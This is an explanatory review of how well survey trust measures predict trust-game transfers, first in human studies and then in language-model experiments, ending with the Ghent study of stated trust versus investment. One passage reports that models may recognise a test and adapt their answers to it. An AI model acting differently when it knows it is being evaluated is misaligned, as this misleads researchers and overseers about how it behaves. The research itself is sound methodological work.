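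The 2007 version adds an explanation for the transfers. Harvard students knew each other well, so their expectations of one another may have differed little, and how much they passed would then have depended on their caution and generosity. German players knew nothing about their partners, so their expectations could vary more. Survey questions about beliefs would therefore predict transfers better in Germany.

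Both explanations are guesses made after the results were known, and the published version calls the one about similarity a conjecture. The German data can't show whether people judged others by themselves, because each person played only one role. The three experiments also differed in their survey questions, how much they multiplied the money and whether recipients started with any money, so similarity between players is only one of several possible reasons for the different results.

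The Rotterdam experiment partly tests the similarity explanation, since its participants also came from a single university's pool. As that explanation predicts, trustworthy participants expected others to be trustworthy. But Li and colleagues found no significant relation between the trust scale and participants' own trustworthiness. With only 125 people in that comparison, the chance of detecting a correlation as small as the .19 found at Harvard was little better than even.

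## Human studies with longer scales and larger samples

A correlation of .1 or .2 is hard to detect with a hundred senders and one or two survey items. To measure trust better, later researchers used longer questionnaires, redesigned games and samples of a thousand or more. If poor measurement had hidden a strong link between trust answers and transfers, some of these changes should have revealed it.

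### A scale built for the purpose

In *Survey and behavioral measurements of interpersonal trust*, Evans and Revelle (2008) blamed the weak results on single-item measures. They also thought existing scales covered only what people expect of others, not their own willingness to make themselves vulnerable. They chose 40 candidate statements from a public pool of personality items, dropped those that three raters found unsuitable, and used the answers of 8,183 website visitors to see which of the rest correlated with each other. Seven statements became the trust scale and 14 a separate trustworthiness scale.

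The trust scale covers more than trust in other people. All seven statements describe distrust or withdrawal, so agreeing with them lowers the score. Only two are about other people's honesty (for example, that most people would lie to get ahead). The rest include statements about avoiding contact with others and being filled with doubts. Trust scores correlated at −.57 with neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel negative emotions.

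The researchers then tested the scale on 90 Northwestern undergraduates. A third of them played only as recipients, which left 60 senders, each with $10. Half of the senders knew they would also play as recipients in a second round, and these students passed more money. After adjustment for this difference, students who scored one standard deviation higher on the trust scale passed .30 standard deviations more on average.

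This link is much stronger than the one found with the general trust question, but its confidence interval runs from about .08 to .52. With 60 senders, a correlation must exceed about .25 to be significant, so any significant estimate will be fairly large, even if the true link is weaker. The partners were also fictitious, and everyone received $10 whatever they chose, although the students learned this only afterwards.

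Evans and Revelle compared their scale with general personality scales, not with the general trust question. In two surveys that gave the same people both short and long measures, the longer ones did no better. *Measures of Interpersonal Trust*, a working paper for the OECD (Carlin, Love and Smith, 2017), reports that in a Spanish survey the three-question scale had a correlation of .06 with transfers, against .07 for the general trust question alone. *Trusting the Trust Game* (Banerjee, Galizzi and Hortala-Vallve, 2021) reports correlations from a British survey of .09 for a composite of questions about trust in various people and .12 for the general trust question. Adding items therefore doesn't seem to be enough to improve prediction. The Northwestern scale may have done better because of what its items cover, or by luck.

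### An all-or-nothing game

Ermisch, Gambetta and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring people's trust*, suspected that the problem was the game, because a sender who can pass any amount may pass half as a gift or risk a little for fun. They designed a game with only two choices. An interviewer visited people at home and gave each of them a £10 note. They could keep it or give it up, in which case an anonymous stranger received £40 and could either keep it all or pay back £22. A sender needed a 45 per cent chance of repayment (10 ÷ 22) to break even on average.

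The players came from households that had once belonged to a long-running British survey, and were somewhat older and poorer than the population. Of the 170 senders, 43 per cent gave up the £10, and half of the recipients repaid them. Senders' answers to the general trust question did not predict whether they gave up the money. Of the 58 who said that most people can be trusted, 43.1 per cent did so, compared with 42.7 per cent of the 103 who said you can't be too careful.

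The data support a weaker conclusion than the researchers' claim that the question has "absolutely no predictive power" for behaviour in their game. With groups of this size, the true difference could be up to about 16 percentage points in either direction, equivalent to a correlation of up to about .16. An experiment this large would fail to detect a true correlation of .12 about two times in three. An all-or-nothing choice also hides differences between people, much as the $15 limit did at Harvard.

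### What happened when recipients also started with money

The Harvard experiment produced the most influential null result. Aksoy, Harwell and colleagues (2018) repeated it with the same protocol in *Measuring trust: A reinvestigation* and also found no correlation between answers to the usual trust questions and transfers. When they instead used the original version of the game, in which both the sender and the recipient start with money, the correlation was significant.

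In the 2017 version of their paper, Aksoy and colleagues explain why the recipient's starting money might matter. Harvard senders had $15, recipients had nothing, and the experimenters doubled the transfer. A sender who dislikes inequality could pass $5 to leave both players with $10, even without expecting anything back. If the recipient also starts with $15, the same transfer leaves the sender with $10 and the recipient with $25. A distrustful sender who dislikes inequality would pass $5 in Harvard's game but nothing in the original one. They argue that such motives made transfers at Harvard a poorer measure of trust and hid the link with the survey answers.

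The successful repetition makes it less likely that the Harvard null result was a fluke. If the explanation is right, the null result reflects a fault in one version of the game and is weak evidence about trust questions in general. But finding a significant correlation in only one version doesn't establish that the two versions differ. If two groups of 95 senders had correlations of .01 and .25, only the second would be significant, yet chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. The original game also triples transfers, so a complete switch to it would have changed the multiplier too.

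Dislike of inequality is also a poor explanation for the Harvard transfers. Most senders passed the full $15, which gave the recipient $30 and left the sender with nothing unless the recipient returned some. A sender who wanted only equality would have passed $5, which would have left each player with $10.

Results from other experiments don't follow the pattern either. The correlation was .12 in Chicago, where recipients started with nothing, and .14 in Germany, where both players started with the same amount. People also have motives other than trust for sending money, even when the recipient starts with some. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated James Cox's comparison and again found signs that transfers partly reflect concern for the other player. The recipient's starting money may affect the correlation, but it probably isn't the main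 reason most studies find a weak one.

### Samples of a thousand or more

Larger studies agree more closely with one another. Carlin and colleagues combined eight studies from seven countries, in which 2,375 senders had answered the general trust question. The overall correlation between their answers and the amounts they sent was .11. It ranged from .05 in Spain and in one American sample to .30 among Mexican students, and was significant in five of the eight studies.

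Banerjee and colleagues surveyed 1,052 people online, in a sample that matched the British population in age, gender and income. In the trust game, both players started with £10, and the experimenters tripled whatever the first player sent. The amount sent had a correlation of .12 with answers to the general trust question, which used a scale from 0 to 10. After adjustment for personal characteristics, people who sent the full £10 answered about one point higher than people who sent nothing. The link remained significant after a correction for testing several survey measures.

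The wording of the question affected how well it predicted transfers. "In general, how much do you trust most people?" seems to measure the same opinion as the general trust question, but its correlation with transfers was only .05. A question about whether a stranger would return a lost wallet had a correlation of .13, as high as that of the general trust question.

The correlation in the British data may also partly reflect something other than trust. In a separate task, respondents decided how much of £10 to give to a stranger who had no say. The amounts they gave correlated with the general trust question at .12, the same as transfers did. Adjusting for generosity, cooperation and caution reduced the estimated link between transfers and trust answers by about a sixth, so generosity doesn't account for all of it. Respondents played the games before answering the survey in the same sitting,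 so some may have adjusted their answers to fit what they had just done. When the researchers extended the analysis to 6,025 people in six other countries, the link was still significant but much smaller, at about .04 standard deviations for each standard deviation of transfers.

Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, separated the survey questions on trust from the game by a week. They tested 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States, and added data from an earlier German study. Each student made two transfers, one that the experimenters doubled and one that they tripled, and the researchers averaged them. Agreement with the statement "I assume that people have only the best intentions" correlated at .20 with the average transfer. Averaging two choices may partly explain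 why this correlation is higher than the British one, although the survey item and the kind of participant also differed.

The correlations of .38 to .56 that Cloléry and colleagues found among French engineering students are well outside this range. Those students first answered the trust question minutes after playing the game, which may have encouraged them to give answers that matched how they had played.

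Noise may weaken the link more than the French retest suggested. In Carlin and colleagues' data, answers to the general trust question given seven months apart correlated at .46 in Spain and .42 in Colombia. Transfers in the Spanish survey were about as unstable. Correcting for noise in the answers alone raised the overall correlation between answers and transfers from .11 to .17, and correcting for noise in transfers as well would raise it to about .25. These corrections treat every change over seven months as noise, so the corrected figures are too high if some people really did become more or less trusting.

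### Countries and individuals

Carlin and colleagues also compared countries. Across 167 trust-game studies from 36 countries, each study's average transfer correlated at .22 with the national average on the general trust question. This correlation was twice the figure for individuals and clearly significant.

Survey answers and transfers can correlate more strongly across country averages than across individuals, because personal differences cancel out in the averages. In an invented example, differences in general trust between countries contribute 1 unit of variance to both answers and transfers. Personal influences add 9 units to each, and the influences on answers are unrelated to those on transfers. The shared part is 1 unit out of 10, so the correlation across individuals is .10. If we average 100 people in each country, the personal variance falls to 9 ÷ 100, or 0.09, while the national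 variance stays at 1. The correlation across country averages is then 1 ÷ 1.09, or about .92.

In this example, the whole correlation comes from differences between countries. Answers can therefore correlate strongly with behaviour between countries without helping to predict which of two people in the same country will pass more.

Carlin and colleagues give a reason to expect something like this. People in one country all play against the same pool of strangers, so accurate opinions of those strangers would be much the same. Opinions should differ more between countries, where strangers may actually differ in trustworthiness.

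The actual correlation between countries is far below .92, so some differences must remain however many people are averaged. Most of the games used students, while the survey averages describe whole populations, and experimenters in different countries followed different procedures.

The evidence for a country-level link is also weaker than one would expect from 167 studies, because studies from the same country share the same survey average and many of the studies were American. When the researchers used one average transfer per country, the correlation rose to .29, but with only 36 countries it was no longer statistically significant (confidence interval about −.04 to .56).

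### Expectations about a particular partner

More specific questions improve prediction far more than longer scales or larger samples do. In *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, Balliet and Van Lange (2013) reviewed studies of social dilemmas, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. They distinguished general trust, measured by trust scales, from a person's expectation of what their partner in the game will do. Across 142 results, these expectations correlated at .58 with people's own cooperation.

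Balliet and Van Lange left out trust games because the players have different roles and take turns, but the British all-or-nothing game shows a similar contrast. Among senders who had weighed up their chances of repayment, 23 per cent of those who thought the chances were worse than even gave up the £10, compared with 70 per cent of the others. This corresponds to a correlation of about .47. In the same experiment, the general trust question did not predict what senders did.

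These figures probably overstate how far expectations drive behaviour. Ermisch and colleagues asked senders about the chances after they had decided, and many of the studies in the meta-analysis also asked afterwards. People may report expectations that justify what they did, or may decide to cooperate first and then assume that others will do the same.

Naming the partner's group has a similar effect. In part of the Spanish survey, people said whether members of a particular region or political party could be trusted, and then played with a partner from that group. The average correlation between their answers and their behaviour in the game was .40, compared with .05 when neither the question nor the game identified anyone. Carlin and colleagues suggest that naming a group makes everyone think of the same people. Naming a group may also evoke loyalty or hostility towards that region or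 party, which has little to do with trust in strangers.

The questions that match behaviour most closely ask people what they would do in the game. In the study by Kosfeld and colleagues, a hypothetical transfer accounted for about 23 per cent of the variation in real transfers, compared with 6 per cent for a general statement about trust. Both figures include differences between countries, without which the correlation for the hypothetical transfer would be roughly .45. This is good evidence that people can predict their own transfers fairly well, but answering a question that describes the game is more like practising it than reporting how much one trusts people in general.

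### A human benchmark

The table shows the correlations between individuals' answers to general trust measures and their transfers. The intervals are approximate.

| Study | Measure | People | Correlation | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ermisch and colleagues | General trust question | 161 | .00 | −.15 to .16 |
| Carlin and colleagues | General trust question | 2,375 | .11 | .07 to .15 |
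| Banerjee and colleagues | General trust question | 1,040 | .12 | .06 to .18 |
| Kosfeld and colleagues | One statement about people's intentions | about 1,850 | .20 | .16 to .25 |
| Evans and Revelle | Seven-item trust scale | 60 | .30 (adjusted) | .08 to .52 |

A reasonable human benchmark for general trust measures is a correlation of .10 to .20 with trust-game transfers, which accounts for 1 to 4 per cent of the variation in transfers. If an AI agent's answers to a general trust questionnaire correlate with its transfers at this level, they predict its behaviour about as well as a person's answers do. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the correlation, a study needs about 780 respondents if the true value is .10, and about a quarter as many if it is .20.

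The benchmark applies only to comparable tests. If researchers average many transfers from each AI agent, they remove much of the noise, so the noise-corrected human figure of about .25 is a fairer comparison. If they ask what the agent expects of a particular partner, or how much it would pass in the game, the comparable human figures are about .4 to .6.

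## Language models as players in the trust game

Comparing AI agents with the human benchmark makes sense only if a language model's transfer measures something similar to what a person's transfer measures. A person in a laboratory gives up money they could have taken home, whereas a language model only writes a number, and usually nobody receives anything.

### How a model plays

The researcher sends the model a prompt, the text it responds to, which explains the rules of the trust game and asks how much to pass. The model writes a reply, and a program picks out the amount. A one-round game often has no recipient, because the researcher only wants to know the amount passed. Many prompts include a system prompt, a set of standing instructions for the whole conversation. It might tell the model to be helpful or to play a persona, a character the researcher describes. Researchers usually start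 each game in a new session, a separate conversation in which the model cannot see its earlier answers.

A language model can send different amounts in response to the same prompt. It writes one piece of text at a time, after calculating a probability for each possible next piece. Suppose the probabilities for the amount are 60 per cent for $5, 25 per cent for $7 and 15 per cent for $10. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours the likelier options. At a temperature of 1, the model uses these probabilities unchanged, and the average transfer over many runs is $6.25. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100 per cent, which gives about 81, 14 and 5 per cent and an average of $5.53. Near 0, it almost always writes $5. Temperature can therefore change the average transfer as well as the spread.

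### Fifty-three personas

*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of AI agents in the trust game. The study covered GPT-4, four other OpenAI models, and three sizes each of Llama 2 and Vicuna, which are downloadable. All date from 2022 or 2023 and are now several generations old. GPT-4 wrote 53 personas, such as a 35-year-old chef in Miami whose parents owned a restaurant. Each model played these characters at a temperature of 1, with $10 to pass, and any amount passed was tripled.

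Most transfers were above zero. GPT-4 passed $6.90 on average, compared with $5.97 for the people in James Cox's experiment. The two larger Llama models passed nearly the same amount whichever persona they played, so there would be little variation for a questionnaire to predict.

Like Cox, Xie and colleagues ran a dictator game, in which the recipient can return nothing. GPT-4's average transfer fell only to $6.30, about 91 per cent of what it sent when repayment was possible, compared with 61 per cent in Cox's experiment. GPT-4's decrease was only just significant in a one-sided test (p = .05), and a two-sided test would have given about .10. Smaller models such as Llama2-13b did not send more when a return was possible.

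The wording may have contributed to this. The dictator prompt omits the statement that the other player can return money, but it doesn't rule out a return. Both prompts also use the word "give", which suggests a gift. More explicit prompts might have produced a larger difference.

GPT-4 distinguished more clearly between relying on a person and relying on chance. In Fetchenhauer and Dunning's gamble, 72 per cent of its personas took the risk when it depended on another player and 21 per cent when it was a lottery. People in that experiment were also more willing to take the risk with another player, but people in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment were more willing to take it with a lottery. Whether GPT-4 resembles people therefore depends on which experiment is used for the comparison.

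Xie and colleagues also had the models write down their beliefs, desires and intentions before choosing an amount. One GPT-4 persona wrote of a strong belief in the goodness of humanity and passed $10, while another wrote that it knew nothing about the other player and passed $5. The researchers argued that the amounts were not random because they followed from the stated reasoning, and counted this as evidence of trust.

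Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, object that a model's written reasoning does not reliably show why it made a choice. Even if the reasoning influences the amount sent, a match between the two is weak evidence of trust, because a model that has just written about the goodness of humanity will tend to continue with a generous number to keep the text coherent. In a stricter test, researchers would ask the model in one session what returns it expects and have it play the game in another.

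### Stated trust, predicted returns and transfers

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, did this with an adapted version of the same game. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI assistants. In one set of about 12,000 documents, users mostly wanted to help others, while in another they mostly wanted to exploit others. The researchers then gave the copies a six-item trust scale, asked how much would come back from a $10 transfer, and had them play the game.

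The copy trained on exploitation scored lower on the trust scale, predicted smaller returns and passed less to an unfamiliar person than the copy trained on helping. This is direct evidence about trust. But the copy trained on exploitation also passed more than the original model, even though the training had lowered its stated trust. Comparing only these two would suggest that lower stated trust goes with larger transfers.

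The pattern was different in a second model, OLMo. The copy trained on helping passed the most ($3.40), followed by the original ($2.30) and the copy trained on exploitation ($1.10), as one would expect. The predicted returns did not follow this order, because the copy trained on exploitation predicted slightly more money back ($13.20 against $12.60). In people, expectations about a particular partner predict behaviour better than general trust does. These results give some reason to doubt that the same holds for language models.

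A further comparison suggests that the transfers did reflect attitudes to people. The researchers showed the models a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the other player had returned little. The Qwen copy trained on exploitation then passed 8 cents on average, but it passed $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return. Neither a general unwillingness to part with money nor a calculation of expected returns can explain that gap, because either would have led the model to pass little in both cases.

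### Feeding a model's predictions back to it

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured what models predict about recipients in general. Asking directly would give one answer to one wording, so they used a procedure that repeatedly returns a model's answer to it in the form of new evidence:

1. The researchers choose a starting value for the share that recipients return, such as .90.
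2. A computer simulates five exchanges in which senders pass $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. Recipients get $75 in total after tripling, and each dollar has a 90 per cent chance of going back.
3. The model sees the five results and predicts what share a recipient would return in a new exchange.
4. The computer uses that prediction to simulate five new exchanges, and the process repeats for 30 rounds.

The model sees only the latest five exchanges, so the influence of the starting value fades while the model's own leaning enters every round. Suppose it leans towards .37 and gives this as much weight as 17 observed dollars. Its new estimate is then

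(17 × .37 + 75 × observed share) ÷ 92.

Starting from .90, the estimate falls on average to .80, then to .72, and is within about .01 of .37 after 20 rounds. Yan and colleagues ran 270 of these chains for each of 20 models, using nine starting values.

GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the returns in human experiments, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns than people make. Newer models are therefore not always more humanlike. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) similarly concludes that people and language models play standard games differently across model generations and prompting methods.

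The match between GPT-4.1 and people is weaker evidence than it looks. The human figures come from a meta-analysis, so their standard deviation of .114 measures how much the averages of whole experiments differ, and individual recipients differ much more. The procedure can also understate a model's uncertainty. In the illustration above, if a model always answered with its best estimate, its predictions would have a standard deviation of about .08, although the standard deviation of the underlying leaning is .11. And because the prompt asked GPT-4.1 to imagine being a behavioural economist, it may have reproduced published results.

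Yan and colleagues also tested whether the predictions forecast GPT-4.1's own returns when it played as a recipient. Estimates from a statistical model that used the predictions had a correlation of .82 with the actual returns. The correlation was .79 when the model instead started by assuming every share was equally likely, so the elicited predictions added little. The test measured only trustworthiness, so it doesn't show how much GPT-4.1 would pass as a sender.

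### Longer memory of past rounds

The number of earlier rounds a model can see also affects its choices. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had pairs or trios of identical models play four games for up to 500 rounds, and varied the number of past rounds they could see from 0 to 80. They tested seven models, and cooperation declined with longer memory in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

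One of the games is called "Trust Game", but neither player makes a transfer. Both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate, so the results concern cooperation more than trust. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated.

| Model | Two past rounds visible | Eighty past rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.7% | 7.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 98.0% | 98.3% |

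GPT-OSS-120B looks far more cooperative than Mistral-7B when both have a short memory, but far less cooperative when both have a long one. A questionnaire's ranking of the two models would therefore predict their behaviour correctly or incorrectly depending on how much history the experimenter had shown them.

The content of the memory seems to matter more than its length. When Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation, much of the cooperation returned. Written reasoning can also change what a model does, even if it poorly explains why the model did it. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9 per cent of the time when it reasoned in writing and always when it gave only its choice.

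### What a transfer measures when nobody is paid

There is a good case for treating a model's transfer as behaviour, because language models act by writing. An AI agent in charge of a bank account would also make a payment by writing an amount, and a model that passes money freely in a game might also make payments freely from the account. Unpaid choices are informative in people as well, since hypothetical transfers predicted real ones fairly well in Kosfeld and colleagues' study.

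One argument against treating a model's transfers as trust is that trusting someone means risking a loss, and the model has nothing to lose because it keeps no money whatever it writes. "How much would you give?" is then a hypothetical question, much like a questionnaire item. If a model's trust score correlated with its transfers, this might show only that it answers two similar questions consistently.

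*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) offered 23 models payment for correct answers on tasks such as addition and sudoku, and found no detectable effect on accuracy. But these tasks test ability, and a model might already be performing as well as it can without the offer. The result doesn't show whether stated payoffs influence a choice between keeping money and passing it on.

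Evidence from the prisoner's dilemma, a game about cooperation, is more relevant. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied all the penalties in the game by the same number, from a hundredth to a thousand. Cooperation changed substantially in five commercial models, often in opposite directions, although the scaling should make no difference to a player who cares only about the penalties. With no penalty larger than 1, all five cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. The models evidently responded to the numbers, but not as players trying to minimise their penalties would.

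Another problem is that a model could give a typical amount from memory. Researchers have published hundreds of trust-game experiments since 1995, and the model's training text probably includes the finding that senders pass about half of their money. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) similarly argues that behaviour that seems to arise from play in a coordination game may come from the training text. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) adds that models may recognise a test and adapt their answers to it. Xie and colleagues made recognition easy by telling the model at the start of the prompt that it was taking part in an experiment.

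Disguising the game is one way to test whether a model is recalling published averages. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes replacing the usual options with a choice between yellow and blue. A trust game could similarly become a story about lending tools to a new neighbour. If models that passed more money in the standard game also lent more in the story, recall would be a less plausible explanation for their choices.

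A model's memory of published research explains its average transfer better than it explains differences between versions of the model. Kumar and colleagues' copies of Qwen had been trained on the same research before their extra training, but they still transferred different amounts. GPT-4's average transfer of $6.90 is therefore weak evidence that it trusts people. A difference between two versions of a model under the same prompt is better evidence that something about the model affects its transfers.

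### What can stand in for individuals

Measuring the correlation between stated trust and transfers requires many pairs of scores, and in human studies each pair comes from one person. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some earlier investment-game studies drew many responses from one model, while others gave the sender a persona. Researchers can also compare different models or prompts. The correlation means something different in each case.

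Comparing models shows whether the ones that report more trust also pass more money. There are few models to compare, and those from one company often share training data and methods. Even with 20 independent models, a correlation must exceed about .44 to be significant.

Giving one model different personas shows whether its questionnaire answers and its transfers in the trust game change together. A high correlation may only mean that the model stays in character, because it can use a prompt's description of someone as trusting in both tasks.

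Comparing prompts shows whether an instruction or a change of wording affects questionnaire answers and trust-game behaviour in the same way. Changes to a prompt can have large effects. Long and Teplica told some models that they were playing against themselves in a game where players contribute to a common pool. When both players had instructions to maximise their own payoff, being told this raised Claude Sonnet 4's contributions by 3.3 points out of 10. The increase was only 0.5 points in a second study, where the researchers reworded the rules, stopped repeating them every round and no longer asked for reasoning.

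Repeated samples from one model under one prompt differ only by chance. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that these samples usually cluster around a single peak, whereas people's choices form several peaks. If the questionnaire and the game take place in separate sessions, nothing links a given set of answers to a given game, so the expected correlation is zero. Running both in one session links them, but the questionnaire answers are then in the model's input, and the model can match its transfer to them.

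The correlation can change sign from one level to another. In this invented example, three models each play three personas. Each cell gives the trust score, from 1 to 10, followed by the transfer.

| Model | Wary persona | Neutral persona | Trusting persona | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, $7 | 3, $8 | 4, $9 | 3, $8 |
| B | 4, $4 | 5, $5 | 6, $6 | 5, $5 |
| C | 6, $1 | 7, $2 | 8, $3 | 7, $2 |

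Within each model, personas with higher trust scores pass more, with a correlation of 1. Across the model averages, the correlation is −1. The negative correlation could arise if the training that made model C agreeable on questionnaires also made it better at working out that a selfish recipient would return nothing. Someone who treated all nine cells as separate individuals would get a correlation of −.71 and could wrongly conclude that giving a model a more trusting persona makes it pass less.

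The correlation across repeated samples from one model could be different again. Suppose model B plays the neutral persona four times, with trust scores of 4, 4, 6 and 6 and transfers of $4, $6, $4 and $6. The averages are still 5 and $5, but the correlation between scores and transfers is zero. Someone choosing between models A, B and C needs the correlation across models, while someone using model B to simulate different people needs the correlation across personas.

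## A direct comparison of stated trust and investment between language models

In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Maarten Buyl, Yousra Fettach, Guillaume Bied and Tijl De Bie of Ghent University tested whether a language model that reports more trust in its partner also hands over more money. They tried 24 ways of winning a model's trust, including small talk. The ways that raised stated trust most were generally not the ones that raised investment most, and for some measures the relationship was clearly negative.

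The researchers collected their data in July 2025 from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and published the final version of the paper in July 2026. All three models are now several generations old.

### How the researchers built trust

In each test, a model dealt with a copy of itself. One copy, the partner, was supposed to win the trust of the other copy, which the researchers then questioned. They used four approaches:

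1. **Small talk.** The two copies exchanged three messages each. The partner's instructions came in eight versions, which told it, for example, to use humour, pay compliments or offer help.
2. **Prewritten dialogue.** The tested copy received one of six finished conversations, as if it had written half of the messages itself. Three of the conversations were between old acquaintances, such as people who make a podcast together, and three were between strangers.
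3. **System prompt.** One of five standing instructions described the partner, for example as a trusted confidant or a long-time collaborator. The shortest version told the tested copy only that it was talking to another language model.
4. **System prompt and small talk.** The tested copy received one of the same five instructions and then chatted with its partner.

The tested copy then answered a single question, and the researchers compared its answer with the same model's answer in a new session with no system prompt or earlier conversation. For small talk, they randomly picked one of 50 conversations for each question. A model's trust answers and investments therefore usually followed different conversations, so only the averages can be compared.

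### A trust scale written for couples

The psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna published the trust scale in 1985 to measure trust between partners in close relationships. The Ghent version has 18 items, six each on dependability (whether the partner has proved honest and reliable), predictability (whether the partner behaves consistently) and faith (expectations about the future, such as whether the partner will always care). The researchers reworded the items so that the partner could ask them directly, as in "Do I behave in a consistent manner?"

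The researchers converted answers on a scale from 1 to 7 to a percentage, with 50 per cent as the neutral point. Half the items express distrust and are scored in reverse, so a model that gave every item the same answer would also score 50 per cent.

Trust in one partner is different from trust in people generally. Someone may trust their spouse completely and still think that most people would cheat them. In human studies, people's expectations of a particular partner predict their behaviour much better than their general trust does, so one might expect a scale about one partner to predict investment well here.

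But those studies asked people what their partner would do in the game. Rempel's scale asks about emotional security and faithfulness, and a person can be sure of a partner's love without trusting them with money. Many of the items also make little sense after six messages. The researchers didn't ask the models how much money they expected back, which would have been closer to the questions that predict behaviour in people.

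### The investment games

The researchers wrote 12 money games, each in three versions with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000, for a total of 36 prompts. The score is the share of the budget the model invests, and a choice to cooperate counts as 100 per cent.

Only two of the 12 games resemble the trust game. In both, the partner asks for money and says it can give back up to two or five times as much. Three others are loans that the partner promises to repay with 10 per cent interest after a week, a month or a year. The rest include a prisoner's dilemma and a project in which both players receive only the smaller of their two investments.

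Four of the games hardly involve trust. In one the model makes a gift, and in another it divides a sum between itself and its partner, with no mention of repayment in either. The other two are joint projects, in which the players invest money, the money grows, and they split the proceeds equally. If the project doubles the money, a model that invests $10 adds $20 to the proceeds and gets half of that back, so it loses nothing by investing, whatever its partner does. If the project multiplies the money by five, the model gets back $25 for its $10, so it should invest everything even if it distrusts its partner.

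A language model can score higher on investment because it is more trusting, more generous or better at arithmetic. The human trust game also has trouble separating trust from generosity, but it at least puts the sender's money at risk.

### Baselines and changes

The table's baselines come from the preprint, which lists three figures for each measure without naming the models. The other columns give the average change, in percentage points, across the three models and all versions of each approach.

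| Measure | Baselines (%) | Small talk | Prewritten dialogue | System prompt | System prompt and small talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependability | 50, 58, 50 | −0.6 | +0.8 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Faith | 50, 50, 61 | +10.5 | +8.8 | +3.3 | +10.0 |
| Predictability | 42, 33, 50 | +4.9 | +4.3 | +1.5 | +3.8 |
| Investment, $10 | 79, 58, 75 | +6.9 | +9.0 | +11.1 | +8.3 |
| Investment, $1,000 | 79, 42, 65 | −2.8 | +4.5 | +10.0 | −0.2 |
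| Investment, $100,000 | 71, 33, 75 | −1.4 | −2.6 | +7.8 | −5.3 |

The models started out close to neutral on most of the trust scale but invested more than half of the budget on average. They invested somewhat less when the stakes were higher.

If the preprint lists the models in the same order each time, the first two had the same average trust score, 47 per cent, but invested 76 and 44 per cent of their budgets. The third scored 54 per cent and invested 72 per cent. Three models are far too few to estimate a correlation, but the first two show that models with equal trust scores can invest very different amounts.

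The averages also hide large differences in how the models responded:

- **GPT-4o** reported much more faith in its partner after a conversation, including a prewritten one, but its investments hardly changed.
- **Gemini** gave higher scores for faith and predictability and a lower one for dependability. It was also the model whose investments rose most consistently.
- **DeepSeek** barely changed its answers on the trust scale. At higher stakes, it invested significantly less after some kinds of trust-building.

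Small changes in a few answers can shift these averages. Each trust figure for one version of an approach averages 18 answers, six from each model, so it changes by 0.9 points if one model moves one step on one item. Each investment figure averages 36 answers and changes by 2.8 points if one model switches from investing nothing to investing the whole budget in one game. Such switches were common, since the models mostly invested nothing, everything or a simple fraction.

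### The correlations

For each measure, Buyl and colleagues ranked the 24 ways of building trust by how much each changed that measure, averaged over the three models. They then calculated how closely the rankings agreed. The table gives the rank correlations between stated trust and investment.

| | $10 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependability | −.05 | −.27 | −.04 |
| Faith | −.12 | −.54 | −.06 |
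| Predictability | −.14 | −.42 | −.09 |

All nine correlations are negative, but most are close to zero. With 24 ways of building trust, a correlation must exceed about .40 in size to be significant, and only those for faith and predictability in the $1,000 games do. Neither would remain significant after a strict correction for nine tests, although faith would miss only narrowly. Even this is too lenient, because the 24 ways are not independent, as many use the same instructions or very similar conversations.

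Measures of the same kind correlated more strongly, at .34 to .64 among the three parts of the trust scale and .18 to .52 among the three budgets. Buyl and colleagues call this highly consistent, but that is too strong for the games. Investments at $10 and $100,000 correlated at just .18, although the prompts differ only in the sum of money. If investment at one budget predicts investment at another so weakly, a trust scale could hardly predict both well.

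The correlations also don't show that both measures rose from the baseline. All 24 ways of building trust increased investment in the $10 games, and all but one increased faith. This suggests that winning a model's trust tends to raise both measures, at least at low stakes. The correlation of −.12 measures only whether the ways that raise faith most also raise investment most.

### Why different kinds of measure diverged

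Buyl and colleagues compare the divergence to human trust, which also varies by area of life. For example, people may rely on a friend for comfort but not for financial advice. Much of the pattern has a simpler explanation, though models might make similar distinctions.

A system prompt without conversation raised investment in the $1,000 games by about 10 points and faith by only 3. The approaches that included a conversation raised faith by about 10 points and had much less effect on investment. This contrast produces a negative correlation across all 24 ways of building trust. Leaving out the five system prompts without conversation shrinks the correlation between faith and investment in the $1,000 games from −.54 to about −.23, and the correlation between predictability and investment from −.42 to about −.14. Neither is close to significant with the 19 remaining ways.

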